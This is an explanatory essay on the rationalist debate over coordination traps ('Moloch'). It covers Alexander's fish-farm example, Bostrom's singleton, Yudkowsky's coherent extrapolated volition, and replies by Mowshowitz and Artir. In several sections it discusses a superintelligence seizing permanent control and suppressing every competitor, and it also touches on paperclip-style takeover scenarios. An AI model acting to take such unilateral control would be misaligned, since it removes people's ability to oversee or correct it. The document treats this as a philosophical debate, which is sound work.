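# The rationalist debate over whether superintelligence or institutions should solve coordination problems

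## Coordination problems and the meaning of Moloch

A coordination problem arises when people acting separately reach a result that they all like less than one they could have reached together. Overfishing is a familiar example. Economists have studied these problems for decades, but since 2014 a group of writers, most of them bloggers, has argued about how to solve the worst ones. One side hopes that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, will solve them. The other would rather improve existing laws, contracts and markets.

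Most of these writers belong to the rationalist community or have ties to it. The community is a loose network of bloggers, researchers and readers that formed around the website LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members share an interest in reasoning well and a worry that advanced AI could end badly for humanity.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander started the dispute with his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which describes fourteen situations in which everybody can see a better arrangement but nobody can get to it. He named the force behind them Moloch, after the god of child sacrifice in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", and concluded that only a superintelligence sharing human values could defeat it for good. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, and others argue that competition does far less damage than Alexander claims. Some critics accept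 much of his account of the problem but doubt his solution.

### The fish farms

The example the argument relies on most is older than the essay. Alexander first used it against strict libertarianism, in a document he wrote in 2010 and revised in 2013, according to *The Non-Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a reply on the blog Nintil. In the version he later reposted, *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a thousand competing companies each own one fish farm on the same lake.

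A thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. But each farm's waste lowers the income of every farm on the lake, including its own, by $1 a month, so together the farms' waste costs each of them $1,000 and nobody makes any money. Then someone invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If all thousand farms run one, each earns $700 a month.

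A farmer called Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999, while the other farms earn $699. His neighbours copy him. Once four hundred farms have stopped filtering, each of them earns $600, less than the $700 every farm earned at the start, and the farms that still filter earn only $300.

In general, if *k* farms run without a filter, a farm with a filter earns 700 − *k* dollars a month and a farm without one earns 1,000 − *k*.

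| Farms without a filter | Each farm with a filter earns | Each farm without a filter earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

Alexander supplies the figures for 0, 1, 400 and 1,000 polluters, and the other two rows follow from the same rule. The rule also implies, though he doesn't spell it out, that a farmer always earns more by switching off the filter. A farm that filters while *k* others pollute earns 700 − *k* dollars a month. If it stops filtering, there are *k* + 1 polluters and it earns 999 − *k*. The farmer therefore gains $299 however many others pollute, but the decision costs the other 999 farms $1 each. A thousand such decisions reduce the total profit from $700,000 a month to nothing, even though none of the farmers is stupid or lacks information.

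Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard story, the police press two prisoners to inform on each other. Each prisoner does better by informing, whatever the other does, but the pair does best if both keep quiet. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking explains it this way in a conversation with Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, who describes Moloch as usually involving a version with many players. Textbooks define the game by four payoffs: the temptation *T* of defecting alone, the reward *R* when everyone cooperates, the punishment *P* when everyone defects, and the sucker's payoff *S* for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. In the lake example, the four payoffs are 999, 700, 0 and −299.

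To stop the pollution, all the farmers except Mike sign a Filter Pact. Mike goes on polluting and earns $999, while the signers earn $699. He is free riding, because he enjoys clean water that other people pay for. A pact can still benefit its members even if many farms stay out. If *m* farms sign and keep their word while the rest pollute, each signer earns *m* − 300 dollars and each outsider earns *m*, so any pact with more than 300 members leaves those members better off than no pact would. But whatever the pact's size, a member could earn $299 more by leaving, which is why Alexander expects a voluntary pact to unravel.

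He anticipates two objections. The first is that the farmers could divide the lake into private plots. He chose fish farming because waste drifts across property lines, so each owner would still foul the others' water. The second is that sensible people would keep a pact that benefits them all. He points to the cod fishery off Canada, where fishermen heard the warnings of collapse but kept fishing because other crews would have taken whatever they left. This example shows that real people can fall into the trap but not how often they do, which is the subject of a good part of the later dispute.

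### What makes a trap multipolar

Alexander fears something worse than free riding alone. The same FAQ illustrates free riding with a boycott. A million customers each pay Wanda $100 a year for widgets, while her rival Wayland charges $150 for equally good ones. Wanda then does something appalling that earns her an extra $10 million a year. A customer who leaves in protest pays $50 more and costs Wanda $100, so Wanda loses more than she gained only if more than 100,000 customers leave, and each would rather the others did it. This is a real coordination problem, but a customer who boycotts anyway loses only $50, and no less scrupulous customer replaces her.

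When the other 999 fish farms have given up their filters, the last one to run a filter loses $299 a month and eventually closes. A multipolar trap is this harsher sort of coordination problem, in which any competitor can gain an edge by sacrificing a shared value, so all must sacrifice it or lose. ("Multipolar" means that there are several centres of power and none in charge.) Alexander illustrates it with rats on an island. At first there is plenty to eat and the rats make art. Then they breed up to the limit of the food supply. A sect that gives up art to spend more time foraging loses fewer of its young in each generation, and after enough generations no rat makes art, though none ever decided that art was worthless. His human examples include countries that buy missiles because their neighbours do, and families who take on a second job to outbid one another for houses near good schools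 but end up with the same houses as before.

The rat example also shows that the trap can work without anyone making a choice. Let *x* be the share of farms on the lake that filter, and suppose that each kind of farm spreads or dies out according to its earnings. In the usual model, *x* changes at a rate proportional to *x*(1 − *x*) multiplied by the earnings gap, which is a filtering farm's earnings minus a polluting farm's. On the lake that gap is always −$300, so *x* falls towards zero from any starting point below 100 per cent. Persuading some farmers to be public-spirited raises *x* for a while, but it then falls again. The decline reverses only if the gap becomes positive, in which case filtering spreads to every farm.

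Alexander acknowledges that four of his fourteen cases, which concern education, science, corporate subsidies and the United States Congress, don't fit this pattern. Competition in them is too weak to ruin anybody, so the result is only waste. Scientists, for instance, might all prefer stricter statistical methods, but the first to adopt them would publish fewer striking results. Alexander thinks that they would follow along if everyone else switched. If he is right, the remedy differs from the one for the lake, because a field that switched together would have no reason to switch back, while each fish farmer could still gain $299 a month by disconnecting his filter.

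The fourteen cases share a contrast, which Alexander repeats after nearly every one, between what is visible from a "god's-eye view" and what anyone can do "from within the system". Someone with a god's-eye view, who could set everybody's actions at once, would solve the lake problem by turning on all the filters. A farmer within the system controls only one filter and does best by switching it off. Moloch is Alexander's name for whatever keeps people within the system from reaching the outcome that is visible from outside it. He explains that he personifies the system as a demon because doing so makes clear how far it is from being an agent with its own purposes.

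Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that the name "Moloch" explains anything, and he put his doubts into a parody, *Meditations on Mot*. Its characters discuss a rival god, Mot, who stands for lack of technology. One of them, Allen, objects that Mot adds nothing to the explanation. Where regulators stifle research, one can simply blame overregulation, and if nobody has yet uploaded a human mind to a computer, the reason is that science is hard. Another character, Carl, agrees, then asks why the same objections don't count against blaming the world's troubles on lack of coordination. This is a fair criticism of anyone who says "Moloch" and stops there. It is much weaker against the fish farm example, where the payoffs explain the outcome and the name could be dropped without loss. Elsewhere, too, an appeal to Moloch is useful when it specifies the competitors, the value they give up and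 the advantage they gain by doing so, and includes some evidence that those who refuse really do lose.

### Agreements plus enforcement

In the FAQ, Steve solves the problem by declaring himself King of the Lake and threatening force against anyone without a filter. Since a farm gains $299 a month by polluting, the penalty only has to exceed that amount to make filtering the better choice for every farm, whatever the others do. If his inspectors catch only one polluter in ten, the penalty has to exceed $2,990. Enforcement is worthwhile as long as inspections cost less than the $700,000 a month that the farms together gain from clean water.

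In the later essay, Alexander generalises from the king. He writes that government has two active ingredients, laws and violence, or more abstractly "agreements plus enforcement mechanism". Many things besides governments have both. A school can ban cheating and punish cheats, but students who shun cheats also enforce a rule, without any official involved. In this debate, an institution is any lasting set of rules with some means of enforcing them, including social norms and guilds as well as courts and parliaments.

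Alexander points out, however, that the people in institutions also compete. Officials who think they need corporate donations to win elections will keep subsidies that hardly anyone defends on principle. Governments limit arms races within their borders by keeping a monopoly on force, but no higher authority has such a monopoly to limit arms races between governments.

This explains the interest in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-maker that can prevent threats to its own position. A singleton is different from a superintelligence, and the debate goes wrong when people confuse the two. A world government secure against all rivals would be a singleton even without AI, while five competing superintelligences would not be one and might be caught in a coordination trap of their own. Alexander wants a superintelligence that rules alone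 and protects human values, which he calls a gardener.

Alexander used the example of the fish farms on the lake to support two different conclusions. In the FAQ, he used it to argue for ordinary government regulation. Four years after first writing the FAQ, he quoted it in the essay while arguing for a ruler for the whole universe. The example doesn't show which remedy is better, because either one would clean the water.

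### Local traps and the long-run race

The problems differ in size. The lake, the cod fishery and the school-district houses are local traps, each with a known set of participants and a particular loss, and someone outside the trap could in principle step in. Alexander's larger fear is of a race that nobody stands outside. As technology creates new ways to gain an advantage by giving something up, competitors might eventually give up everything they can, starting with leisure and art and ending with consciousness. Bostrom describes the last stage as a Disneyland with no children, in which a dazzling economy keeps running with nobody there to enjoy it.

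A question on LessWrong distinguished local coordination problems from the global one. It dates from 2018 or later, since one answer recommends *Radical Markets*, published that year. The questioner had read Alexander's essay, which offers a superintelligent gardener as the solution. They wrote that there were projects against specific local problems, but apparently none outside AI that took on the global one. They asked whether they had missed such a project, whether AI was for some reason the only plausible answer, or whether people had simply not tried. A clarification added that defeating Moloch "globally" meant keeping humanity from the very worst outcome, the one in Bostrom's image, rather than solving every local problem for ever.

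The few answers had little substance. One recommended *Radical Markets* for its ways of funding public goods. Another named Game B, a discussion among people who hope to create social norms that defeat Moloch, but when a sceptical reader asked for three specific examples of what it had produced, nobody gave any. With so few replies, this is weak evidence that no such projects exist, but it suggests that readers of that site had thought much harder about the AI route than about any other.

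The two problems need to be kept separate because evidence about one is little help in judging the other. Alexander himself says in the FAQ that fisheries with government quotas do much better than those without, so institutions can overcome a local trap. That doesn't show they could hold out for centuries against every competitor on Earth, including some that nobody has built yet. Likewise, pessimism about the distant future is no reason to give up on protecting fisheries now.

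Alexander argues that competition will in the long run destroy everything people value unless a superintelligence that shares human values takes permanent control. Mowshowitz and others reply that real competition is seldom that intense, and that it preserves and often rewards much of what Alexander expects it to destroy. A third group agrees that coordination failures are serious but would address them with better institutions, contracts and markets, because they think nobody has shown that a superintelligent ruler would be safe or would even work.

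## The case for a single superintelligent coordinator

Alexander ends *Meditations on Moloch* by urging readers to help build a superintelligence that shares human values. He mixes his argument with poetry, jokes and a vision he had in Las Vegas, and he doesn't number his steps. They run roughly as follows, in order. "Argued" marks a step he supports with reasons or examples, and "asserted" marks one he states with little support.

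1. Sufficiently intense competition is a multipolar trap, so competitors eventually give up every value that they can trade for an edge. (Argued, from ten examples.)
2. Four things now hold this process back: excess resources, physical limits, competition that happens to serve human values, and coordination. (Argued, from examples. He treats the list as complete without arguing that it is.)
3. Technology creates new chances to give things up, and it removes the protection that resources, physical limits and useful competition now provide. (Argued.)
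4. Coordination among humans won't be strong enough to replace that protection. (Argued, more briefly.)
5. Unless something changes, competition will therefore destroy everything people value, including consciousness. (Inferred from the steps above.)
6. The only way to prevent this is to put a gardener in charge of the whole universe. (He argues that smaller gardens would fail, and asserts that nothing else would work.)
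7. Once people build machines smarter than themselves, those machines will improve so quickly that one of them may get permanently ahead of everybody else. (Asserted, on the authority of Bostrom.)
8. That machine could share human values. (Asserted.)
9. People who care about art, science, love and philosophy should therefore try to make sure that it does. (The conclusion.)

In one version of the essay's opening, Alexander lists what he had been reading that month: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Ginsberg's poem, and "On Gnon" by the philosopher Nick Land. He took from Bostrom the idea of a machine that could end the competition. Land belongs to a group of writers hostile to democracy, whom Alexander answers in the second half of the essay.

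### What holds the traps in check

Alexander argues that people still have time for art, even though competition reliably destroys values, partly because resources are unusually plentiful. He compares the present to the arrival of a dead whale on the sea floor, where animals that normally starve suddenly have more food than they can eat. He calls this period the "dream time", a phrase he takes from the economist Robin Hanson. While it lasts, people can spend their time on music or philosophy without losing out to rivals who do neither. It lasts only as long as resources grow faster than the population.

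Physical limits also keep the race to the bottom from going all the way. A slave owner who gave his slaves no food or sleep would get less work from them, however hard he whipped them. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that many ancient owners did better by paying their slaves wages or letting them buy their freedom. An owner can't watch a slave all day, and whipping a philosopher won't improve his philosophy. Technology weakens these limits. Alexander imagines meal replacements and stimulants for slaves who need to eat and sleep, satellite tracking for those who run away, and tranquillisers for those too distressed to work. A robot would need none of these, and he leaves the reader to imagine what would then happen to the slaves.

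Another physical limit is that women can have only about one baby every nine months, and each child then needs eighteen years of care. Alexander discusses Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as they can. Its supporters calculate that if they began as 2 per cent of the population and had eight children per family, while everyone else had two, they would make up half the population within three generations. The arithmetic works, since the movement would quadruple relative to everyone else in each generation, taking the ratio from 2:98 to 128:98. But they also admit that 80 per cent of very religious children leave their church as adults. At that rate only 1.6 of the eight children would stay, and the movement's share would fall.

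A mind that ran on a computer could escape both restrictions, because its copies would need no childhood and would start with its beliefs. If one program copied itself every day, and every copy did the same, there would be more than a billion programs after thirty days. Unless everyone agreed not to do this, the copiers would use up the surplus and push everybody back to subsistence. Technology produced the surplus that lets people make art, but Alexander expects that technology will eventually use it up.

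The writer Kaj Sotala had made a similar argument in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012). Organisms keep burdensome traits only while their surroundings require them. Polar bears have thick fur because the Arctic is cold. If it warmed up, they would either lose the fur over generations or be replaced by animals that never had it. Sotala thinks much of human nature may be like the fur. People may have separate identities only because they can't link their brains together, and they may be conscious only because their habits sometimes fail and something has to deal with the error. If technology removed these constraints, minds without an identity or consciousness might do better than minds with them.

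Sotala drew on a possibility Bostrom raised in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), an early version of the "Disneyland with no children" scenario. In it, people hand over one kind of thinking after another to outside programs that aren't conscious. Each step saves effort, and by the end none of the thinking involves anyone's experience.

### The coffee plantation

Competition can protect what people value if the way to win is to give them what they want. Alexander imagines an Ethiopian coffee plantation that sells to Americans and is competing with other plantations to survive. Its owner would sacrifice anything for an advantage, but if quality falls too far, the Americans will stop buying, and if wages or working conditions get too bad, the Ethiopians will stop working for him. Alexander considers this one of civilisation's greatest advances and credits it for the success of capitalist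 democracies.

He also thinks it is fragile, because the owner looks after these people only as long as his profits depend on it. If the owner discovers a pesticide that increases the yield but makes coffee drinkers ill, he can use it without losing sales as long as neither his customers nor the government knows about it. If a baby boom leaves five workers competing for each job, he can cut wages to whatever the workers can physically survive on. If somebody invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, he no longer needs the workers at all. A rare bird that nests on his land has no protection to begin with, unless enough of his workers or customers care about birds.

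This would happen even if the owner weren't greedy. If his rivals used the pesticide and he didn't, he would go out of business and they would take over his market.

Alexander expects machines to eventually replace workers with an IQ of 80, then workers with an IQ of 120, then everyone. People who can't sell their labour soon have little money to spend, so the market stops responding to them as customers too. He acknowledges that others dispute this effect of automation on jobs and wages, but he calls it obvious and doesn't argue for it.

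Democracy has the same weakness, since politicians look after voters only as much as they must to win elections. Alexander thinks shorter prison sentences would be better policy, but a politician who supports them risks being blamed for any crime a released prisoner commits. Better knowledge of psychology and public relations would widen the gap between good policy and electable policy. He asks readers to imagine a country where laboratories invent new diseases all day and have a legal right to put them in the water supply. He suggests that think tanks, free speech and the internet do much the same for propaganda. At worst, a ruling party could learn to produce unlimited charisma on demand.

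### Why existing institutions would not be enough

Coordination is the one restraint that technology might strengthen, and Alexander grants that the internet helps people find one another and start political movements. But people can enforce an agreement only if they have most of the force on their side, which he puts at 51 per cent. A superintelligence would by definition have more than that, so nobody could enforce anything against it. Coordination also becomes impossible if people invent systems that nobody can control, such as untraceable markets built to get round foolish laws. Alexander understands why people build them, but he thinks that after a few disasters with biological or nuclear weapons everyone would wish that somebody could still stop a sale.

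Even without such inventions, the people in institutions would still have incentives of their own. Alexander argues that incentives shape a civilisation's institutions as the slope of the ground shapes a river's course, so anyone who knows the incentives can predict what the institutions will look like. People can change the incentives, as they can dig canals to redirect a river, but only when they have an incentive to do so. Looking down at the casinos of Las Vegas, he couldn't think of a single philosophy that would recommend building replicas of Venice and Rome in a desert. They exist because gambling exploits a quirk of the human brain, laws vary from place to place, and each developer could get a little richer by building one.

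Alexander contrasts the United States, which tries to control its officials' incentives by dividing power between branches and levels of government, with Saudi Arabia, which just puts one man in charge. He thinks the argument for monarchy is better than its reputation. An official who wants to keep his job has to do what his voters, donors or superiors reward. Alexander calls a monarch an "unincentivized incentivizer" because he has already won every competition open to him and can set everyone else's incentives without having any that distort his own decisions.

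A country ruled by one person depends on that person's whims. Alexander's example is Caligula, under whom Rome could make decisions that no committee would have approved. He sees a trade-off between liberty and authority. People with nobody in charge fall into every coordination trap, but a ruler with enough power to keep them out may be a Stalin. Alexander offers no solution for human governments and says that people may have to accept, reluctantly, that the problem is hard.

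Some readers replied that no real monarch stands outside the competition, because he has to keep his generals and officials happy to stay in power. If so, monarchy risks tyranny without providing the freedom from incentives that was supposed to justify it. The argument for a gardener can survive this objection only if the gardener doesn't depend on such supporters.

The strongest supporters of authority in the essay are the neoreactionaries, bloggers who wanted to replace democracy with something closer to monarchy. In a retrospective, *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, Alexander recalls that he looked into the movement, decided it was bad and wrote a 30,000-word rebuttal. The movement's supporters and enemies both assumed that anyone who gave it so much attention must secretly like it. In *Meditations on Moloch*, he accepts much of what these writers say about the problem but rejects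 all their remedies.

The best known of them is Land. According to The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right*, he resigned from Warwick University in 1998, later moved to Shanghai, and set out his case against democracy in "The Dark Enlightenment", an essay of more than 27,000 words. He argues that societies decline when they ignore the laws of "Gnon", his shorthand for "Nature and Nature's God", so people should learn to obey them. He also favors "exit", which means leaving an arrangement one dislikes instead of trying to reform it. *book review xenosystems*, a review of his collected blog posts, describes how he connects exit with science, capitalism and evolution. Every exit creates another competitor, which is nearly the opposite of what Alexander wants.

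Alexander answers Land with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any degree of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If that is true, whatever wins an unrestrained competition may be extremely clever and care about nothing that humans value. Obeying Gnon might help a civilisation survive longer, but it would not lead the eventual winner to spare it.

Another neoreactionary, Warg Franklin, didn't want to obey Gnon. In "Capturing Gnon", he named four forces that shape societies (capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of ideas) and proposed controlling them within a planned, traditional society with a strong central authority. Alexander praises Franklin's account of the problem more warmly than almost anything else in his own essay. He thinks much less of a reply by the blogger Hurlock, who considered such planning naive and trusted the order that emerges without it. Alexander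 thinks no such benevolent order exists, and that any good things competition has produced so far are by-products it may destroy at the next stage.

Alexander's objection to Franklin is that the planned society would have neighbours. If it bans dangerous research, keeps out harmful ideas and makes its businesses serve human interests, countries that don't will gain an advantage from each thing they are willing to give up. The society can refuse to follow them and eventually lose to their armies, companies or diseases. It can copy them and lose what it was protecting. Or it can spend more and more on its defences, which leaves less for everything else. Alexander adds that its rulers couldn't choose what kind of traditional society to have, because competition from outside would decide which kinds survived.

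This argument extends the problem of the rats on their island to whole societies. It also explains why he won't settle for a well-governed country, or even a well-governed planet if it had rivals elsewhere. He foresees two endings if nothing intervenes. In one, which he associates with Yudkowsky, a superintelligence with some arbitrary goal turns the universe into paper clips. In the other, which he takes from Hanson, computer copies of human minds edit themselves to compete better until they no longer want anything that humans wanted, though he notes that Hanson doesn't regard this as a nightmare.

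### One entity permanently ahead

Bostrom was discussing a world without rivals as early as 1998, when he defended what he called the singleton hypothesis on a mailing list. He pointed out that the hypothesis does not specify which goals a singleton would adopt. One possible goal he mentioned was to let humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion.

Several years later, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gave a fuller account, adding that a singleton must have effective control over major features of its territory, such as taxation, as well as prevent threats to its own position. These threats can be internal or external, so a king threatened by his generals doesn't qualify, nor does a government of the whole Earth if independent space colonies are within reach.

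The singleton hypothesis holds that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and Bostrom thought it more likely true than not. Human societies have tended to get larger, from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international alliances. Better surveillance or lie detection might continue the trend, while widespread cryptography could work against it. Bostrom also thought a singleton with good enough security might last forever.

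Bostrom lists four dangers that a good singleton could avert. It could prevent an arms race with new weapons, and a race to colonise space in which, according to a model by Hanson, the competitors use up the resources they are competing for. If formed early enough, it could also stop one state or group from seizing a decisive technology and using it against everyone else. Finally, it could prevent evolution from taking a disastrous direction by changing which traits help their owners survive and multiply. In the fish-farm example, that would mean making it permanently more profitable to run a filter than to pollute.

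Bostrom also lists drawbacks. If one state adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, so none of these checks could correct it. A singleton might also need an expensive bureaucracy, and an attempt to create one by force could start a war.

He counts more kinds of singleton than Alexander does. His examples include a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, and a moral code with no ruler, whose followers would treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Suppose that following the code means giving up *c*, and that it would bring a benefit *b* if everyone followed it. If only a share *x* of people follow it and the benefit shrinks in proportion to *bx*, even selfish people have a reason to join once *x* is greater than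 *c*/*b*, as long as followers can tell who is cheating. Alexander says that an effective world government would soon end military build-ups, but he chooses a superintelligent machine as the gardener without explaining why a world government couldn't fill that role.

Alexander takes the idea of this machine from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He reasons that once people can design a machine smarter than themselves, that machine can by definition design one smarter still, and so on until the process reaches physical limits. He expects each round to be so quick that the first machine to start might end up far ahead of everyone else.

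He gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose that two projects each double in capability every *d* months and that one is *L* months ahead. The leader is then always 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. If capability doubles every two years, a six-month lead makes the leader about 19 per cent more capable. If it doubles every week, the same lead equals 26 doublings and makes the leader about 67 million times as capable.

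When the leader reached the physical limit, however, it would stop improving, and the follower could catch up. To keep its lead permanently, the leader must therefore also use its advantage to stop the others while it can. Alexander assumes that it could permanently suppress every competitor, including any that wanted its position. He claims only that the speed of the process makes a single winner possible. If several machines were likely to go through this process at the same time, he writes, humanity would be "super-doomed".

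Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* raises the possibility that regulators can't prevent superintelligent machines from appearing, and that machines which respect human life and property then lose to those which don't. Sotala compares this to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral RNA that shed most of their genes in a laboratory because shorter strands copied themselves faster. Concern for humans would similarly put a machine at a disadvantage. So for Alexander's purposes, it isn't enough that some machines have good values, and the one that shares human values has to win.

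### Whose values

Alexander doesn't say how the gardener would learn what humans value, or which humans it would consult. Yudkowsky (2004) had proposed an answer ten years earlier in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The paper begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

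In Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, a superintelligence would work out what people would want under better conditions and act on the wishes they turned out to share. He describes this volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and adds several further conditions. People would also be closer to the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to outgrow hatred, the machine shouldn't count the murder as something he wants. People would also have "grown up farther together", since nobody forms their values alone. The wishes must agree with one another, and the machine should extrapolate them only in ways people would want.

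Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong with an extrapolation: spread, muddle and distance. Spread means the result is unpredictable, as when Fred might equally well become any of several different people. Muddle means Fred's wishes contradict each other, so that he would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. He would agree at once in the box B example, but at the greatest distance he would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

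The machine would consider how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent, though Yudkowsky gives no formula. He also wants the machine to act much more readily on a "no" than on a "yes". Suppose it calculates that people's distant future selves will probably care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That may justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everybody's life with them. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the machine should ask a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess, so that the project would fail safely and visibly.

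This proposal bears directly on the trade-off between tyranny and discoordination. Yudkowsky warns against letting any human politician claim to know what a person really wants over that person's protests, because humans are bad at such guesses and too fond of interfering. He thinks a machine calls for different precautions. He pictured a correctly working machine as an approximation of humanity's own collective will, rather than a ruler trying to please its subjects. In a June 2004 message to a mailing list, he wrote that this collective will could rewrite the machine or decide to replace it with something else.

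LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as it came out, because he had confused a procedure for deciding what the machine should do at the start with a description of a world that would be nice to live in. The same page gives two main objections, that the program would be extremely difficult to write and that human values might not converge. In a later and plainer version of the idea, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the machine does what most existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does, and understood and controlled themselves better. For example, nearly all of them might agree that they don't want to be turned into paper clips, even if they never agreed about other matters.

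Both versions describe a goal to give the machine, but neither explains how to make the machine adopt it. Arbital presents the proposal as something to attempt only if one is already extremely confident that one can align an advanced AI with complicated goals. Yudkowsky had said much the same in 2004. He thought that choosing the goal was easier than building a machine that would keep any chosen goal while rewriting itself and would not wipe out humanity, and he compared arguing about the goal to planning the victory party before the revolution.

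## The reply that competition does not destroy all value

Alexander's case for a gardener depends on his forecast that unchecked competition will eventually destroy everything people value. Several writers who share his interest in coordination problems think the forecast is wrong. They accept that the traps exist, but they think people fall into them less often and get out of them more often than he suggests.

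*Moloch Hasn't Won*, the first post in Mowshowitz's Immoral Mazes series, compares each of Alexander's fourteen cases with what usually happens. Poisons don't keep turning up in coffee, and most people die of something other than cancer. Local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, although Alexander describes them as competing to attract businesses. Scientists have worked together to expose bad statistical methods. The United States has complained for years that Japan and its European allies spend too little on their armed forces, which is odd if every country has to match its rivals' weapons to survive. However, the allies can spend so little partly because the United States protects them, which weakens the example. Mowshowitz more or less concedes Alexander's point about Congress.

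After the philosopher Agnes Callard asked him to comment on Alexander's essay, Robin Hanson pointed out that living things have competed on Earth for about four billion years, and that some of them have had brains for at least the last half billion. He judges that the lives of the creatures with brains were on average worth living, as were the hundred billion or so human lives so far. He doesn't argue for the claim about animals, many of which die soon after birth. But the human lives are enough to show that competition can go on for a very long time without destroying all value.

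Alexander agrees that competition has not yet destroyed all value. He says art and leisure have survived because of four restraints on competition, and he expects technology to remove three of them. The survival of art and leisure to date is therefore evidence against his view only if there is reason to expect these restraints, or others he overlooked, to last.

### Imperfect competition

Mowshowitz looks for such a reason in his next post, *Perfect Competition*. He accepts Alexander's argument that perfect competition would destroy all value. But the world still contains a great deal of value, so competition can't have been perfect.

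Economists define perfect competition as a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, full information and no transport costs. Under those conditions, the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. Mowshowitz points out that no real market meets all the conditions. When he searched online for an example, the top result was farmers' markets, which he had already chosen as his first detailed example of highly imperfect competition.

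The argument is valid, but by itself it shows only that competition has been imperfect so far. Mowshowitz also describes a process that would keep it imperfect. If conditions get so harsh that people can do nothing but compete in the short term, they neglect their children, infrastructure and shared norms. Eventually a new threat arrives, the weakened society collapses, and people start again. He thinks companies often rise and fall in much the same way.

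He also blames some of the damage on people who merely expect perfect competition. He compares them to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. People who are convinced that ruthless rivals will eventually win may likewise become ruthless at once.

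Mowshowitz accepts that competition can be harsh. He calls it "super-perfect" when firms can't easily leave a market and so keep producing at a loss. His examples are ride-sharing and, at times, the airlines. Each firm paid to enter because it hoped for large profits later, and too many firms entered for the same reason.

Some readers objected to his premise that perfect competition would leave people with nothing. Perfect competition reduces economic profit to zero, but economic profit is what someone earns beyond what the same work and money could earn elsewhere. Suppose a baker takes in $100,000 a year, spends $60,000 on rent and flour, and could earn $40,000 in another job. Her economic profit is zero, but she still has $40,000 to live on. One commenter added that wages fall to subsistence only if people have more children whenever they can afford to, which hasn't been true for two centuries.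 The return on capital falls to zero only if capital is extremely abundant. The commenter conceded that cultures with many children might eventually dominate, which would make wages fall.

Mowshowitz replied that he meant a whole unchanging world of perfect competition rather than a single market, and that value is different from profit. The objection still helps identify what would push people down to subsistence, which is a supply of workers that keeps growing until it uses up the surplus. Human populations no longer grow that way, but software that did human work might, since its owners could copy it for the price of the hardware.

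Mowshowitz writes that in a static future with very advanced technology, shocks might cease and the danger would become much greater. He calls this a huge problem, but not the one he is addressing. In the earlier post, he also admits that saying "not today" to Moloch, as people do now, won't work against an artificial general intelligence.

### Repeated games, concern for others and norms

Artir, who writes the blog Nintil, thinks Alexander portrays people as too selfish. In a reply from late 2015, he argues that assuming they are 95 per cent selfish instead of 100 per cent would be enough to change the outcome. He adds that people rarely face a prisoner's dilemma only once, and that smart players who expect to meet again will usually cooperate.

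We can test both claims on the fish farms. Suppose every farmer runs a filter until somebody stops, and then they all stop for good. A farmer who pollutes earns $999 this month and nothing afterwards, while one who keeps filtering earns $700 every month. If *δ* is the chance that the farms will still be in business next month, filtering is worth 700/(1 − *δ*) dollars in total. This exceeds $999 when *δ* is greater than 299/999, or about 30 per cent, and almost any real farm would meet that condition.

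However, the threat works badly among a thousand farms. If each filter has one chance in a thousand of breaking down in a given month, all of them work in only 37 per cent of months. An accident would probably lead the farmers to give up on clean water in the first month. They need a punishment that falls only on the polluter, and somebody to carry it out.

A little concern for others wouldn't save the lake either. A farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs his neighbours $999 in total, so he will leave it on only if he values a neighbour's dollar at more than 30 cents. If being 95 per cent selfish means valuing it at 5 cents, he counts the harm as about $50 and pollutes anyway. But he might well pay a few dollars towards inspections or join the others in shunning Steve, so a small amount of goodwill could support a much larger penalty.

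Artir relies heavily on norms of this kind. Alexander's essay imagines a country where everybody must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who disobeys or objects. Artir doubts that the rule would last. Somebody would tell their relatives over dinner that it was absurd, the relatives wouldn't kill them, and similar conversations would spread until nobody obeyed. He admits adding families and friends to the example, but real societies have them. He makes an exception for sects and for regimes like North Korea, where he thinks people see nothing wrong with the system.

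He also cites research that found no race to the bottom in pollution control, though he accepts some evidence of one in labour regulation. By the end he has narrowed the serious danger to two future cases, neither of which he claims to have solved: a world of competing computer copies of human minds, and a superintelligence with bad goals.

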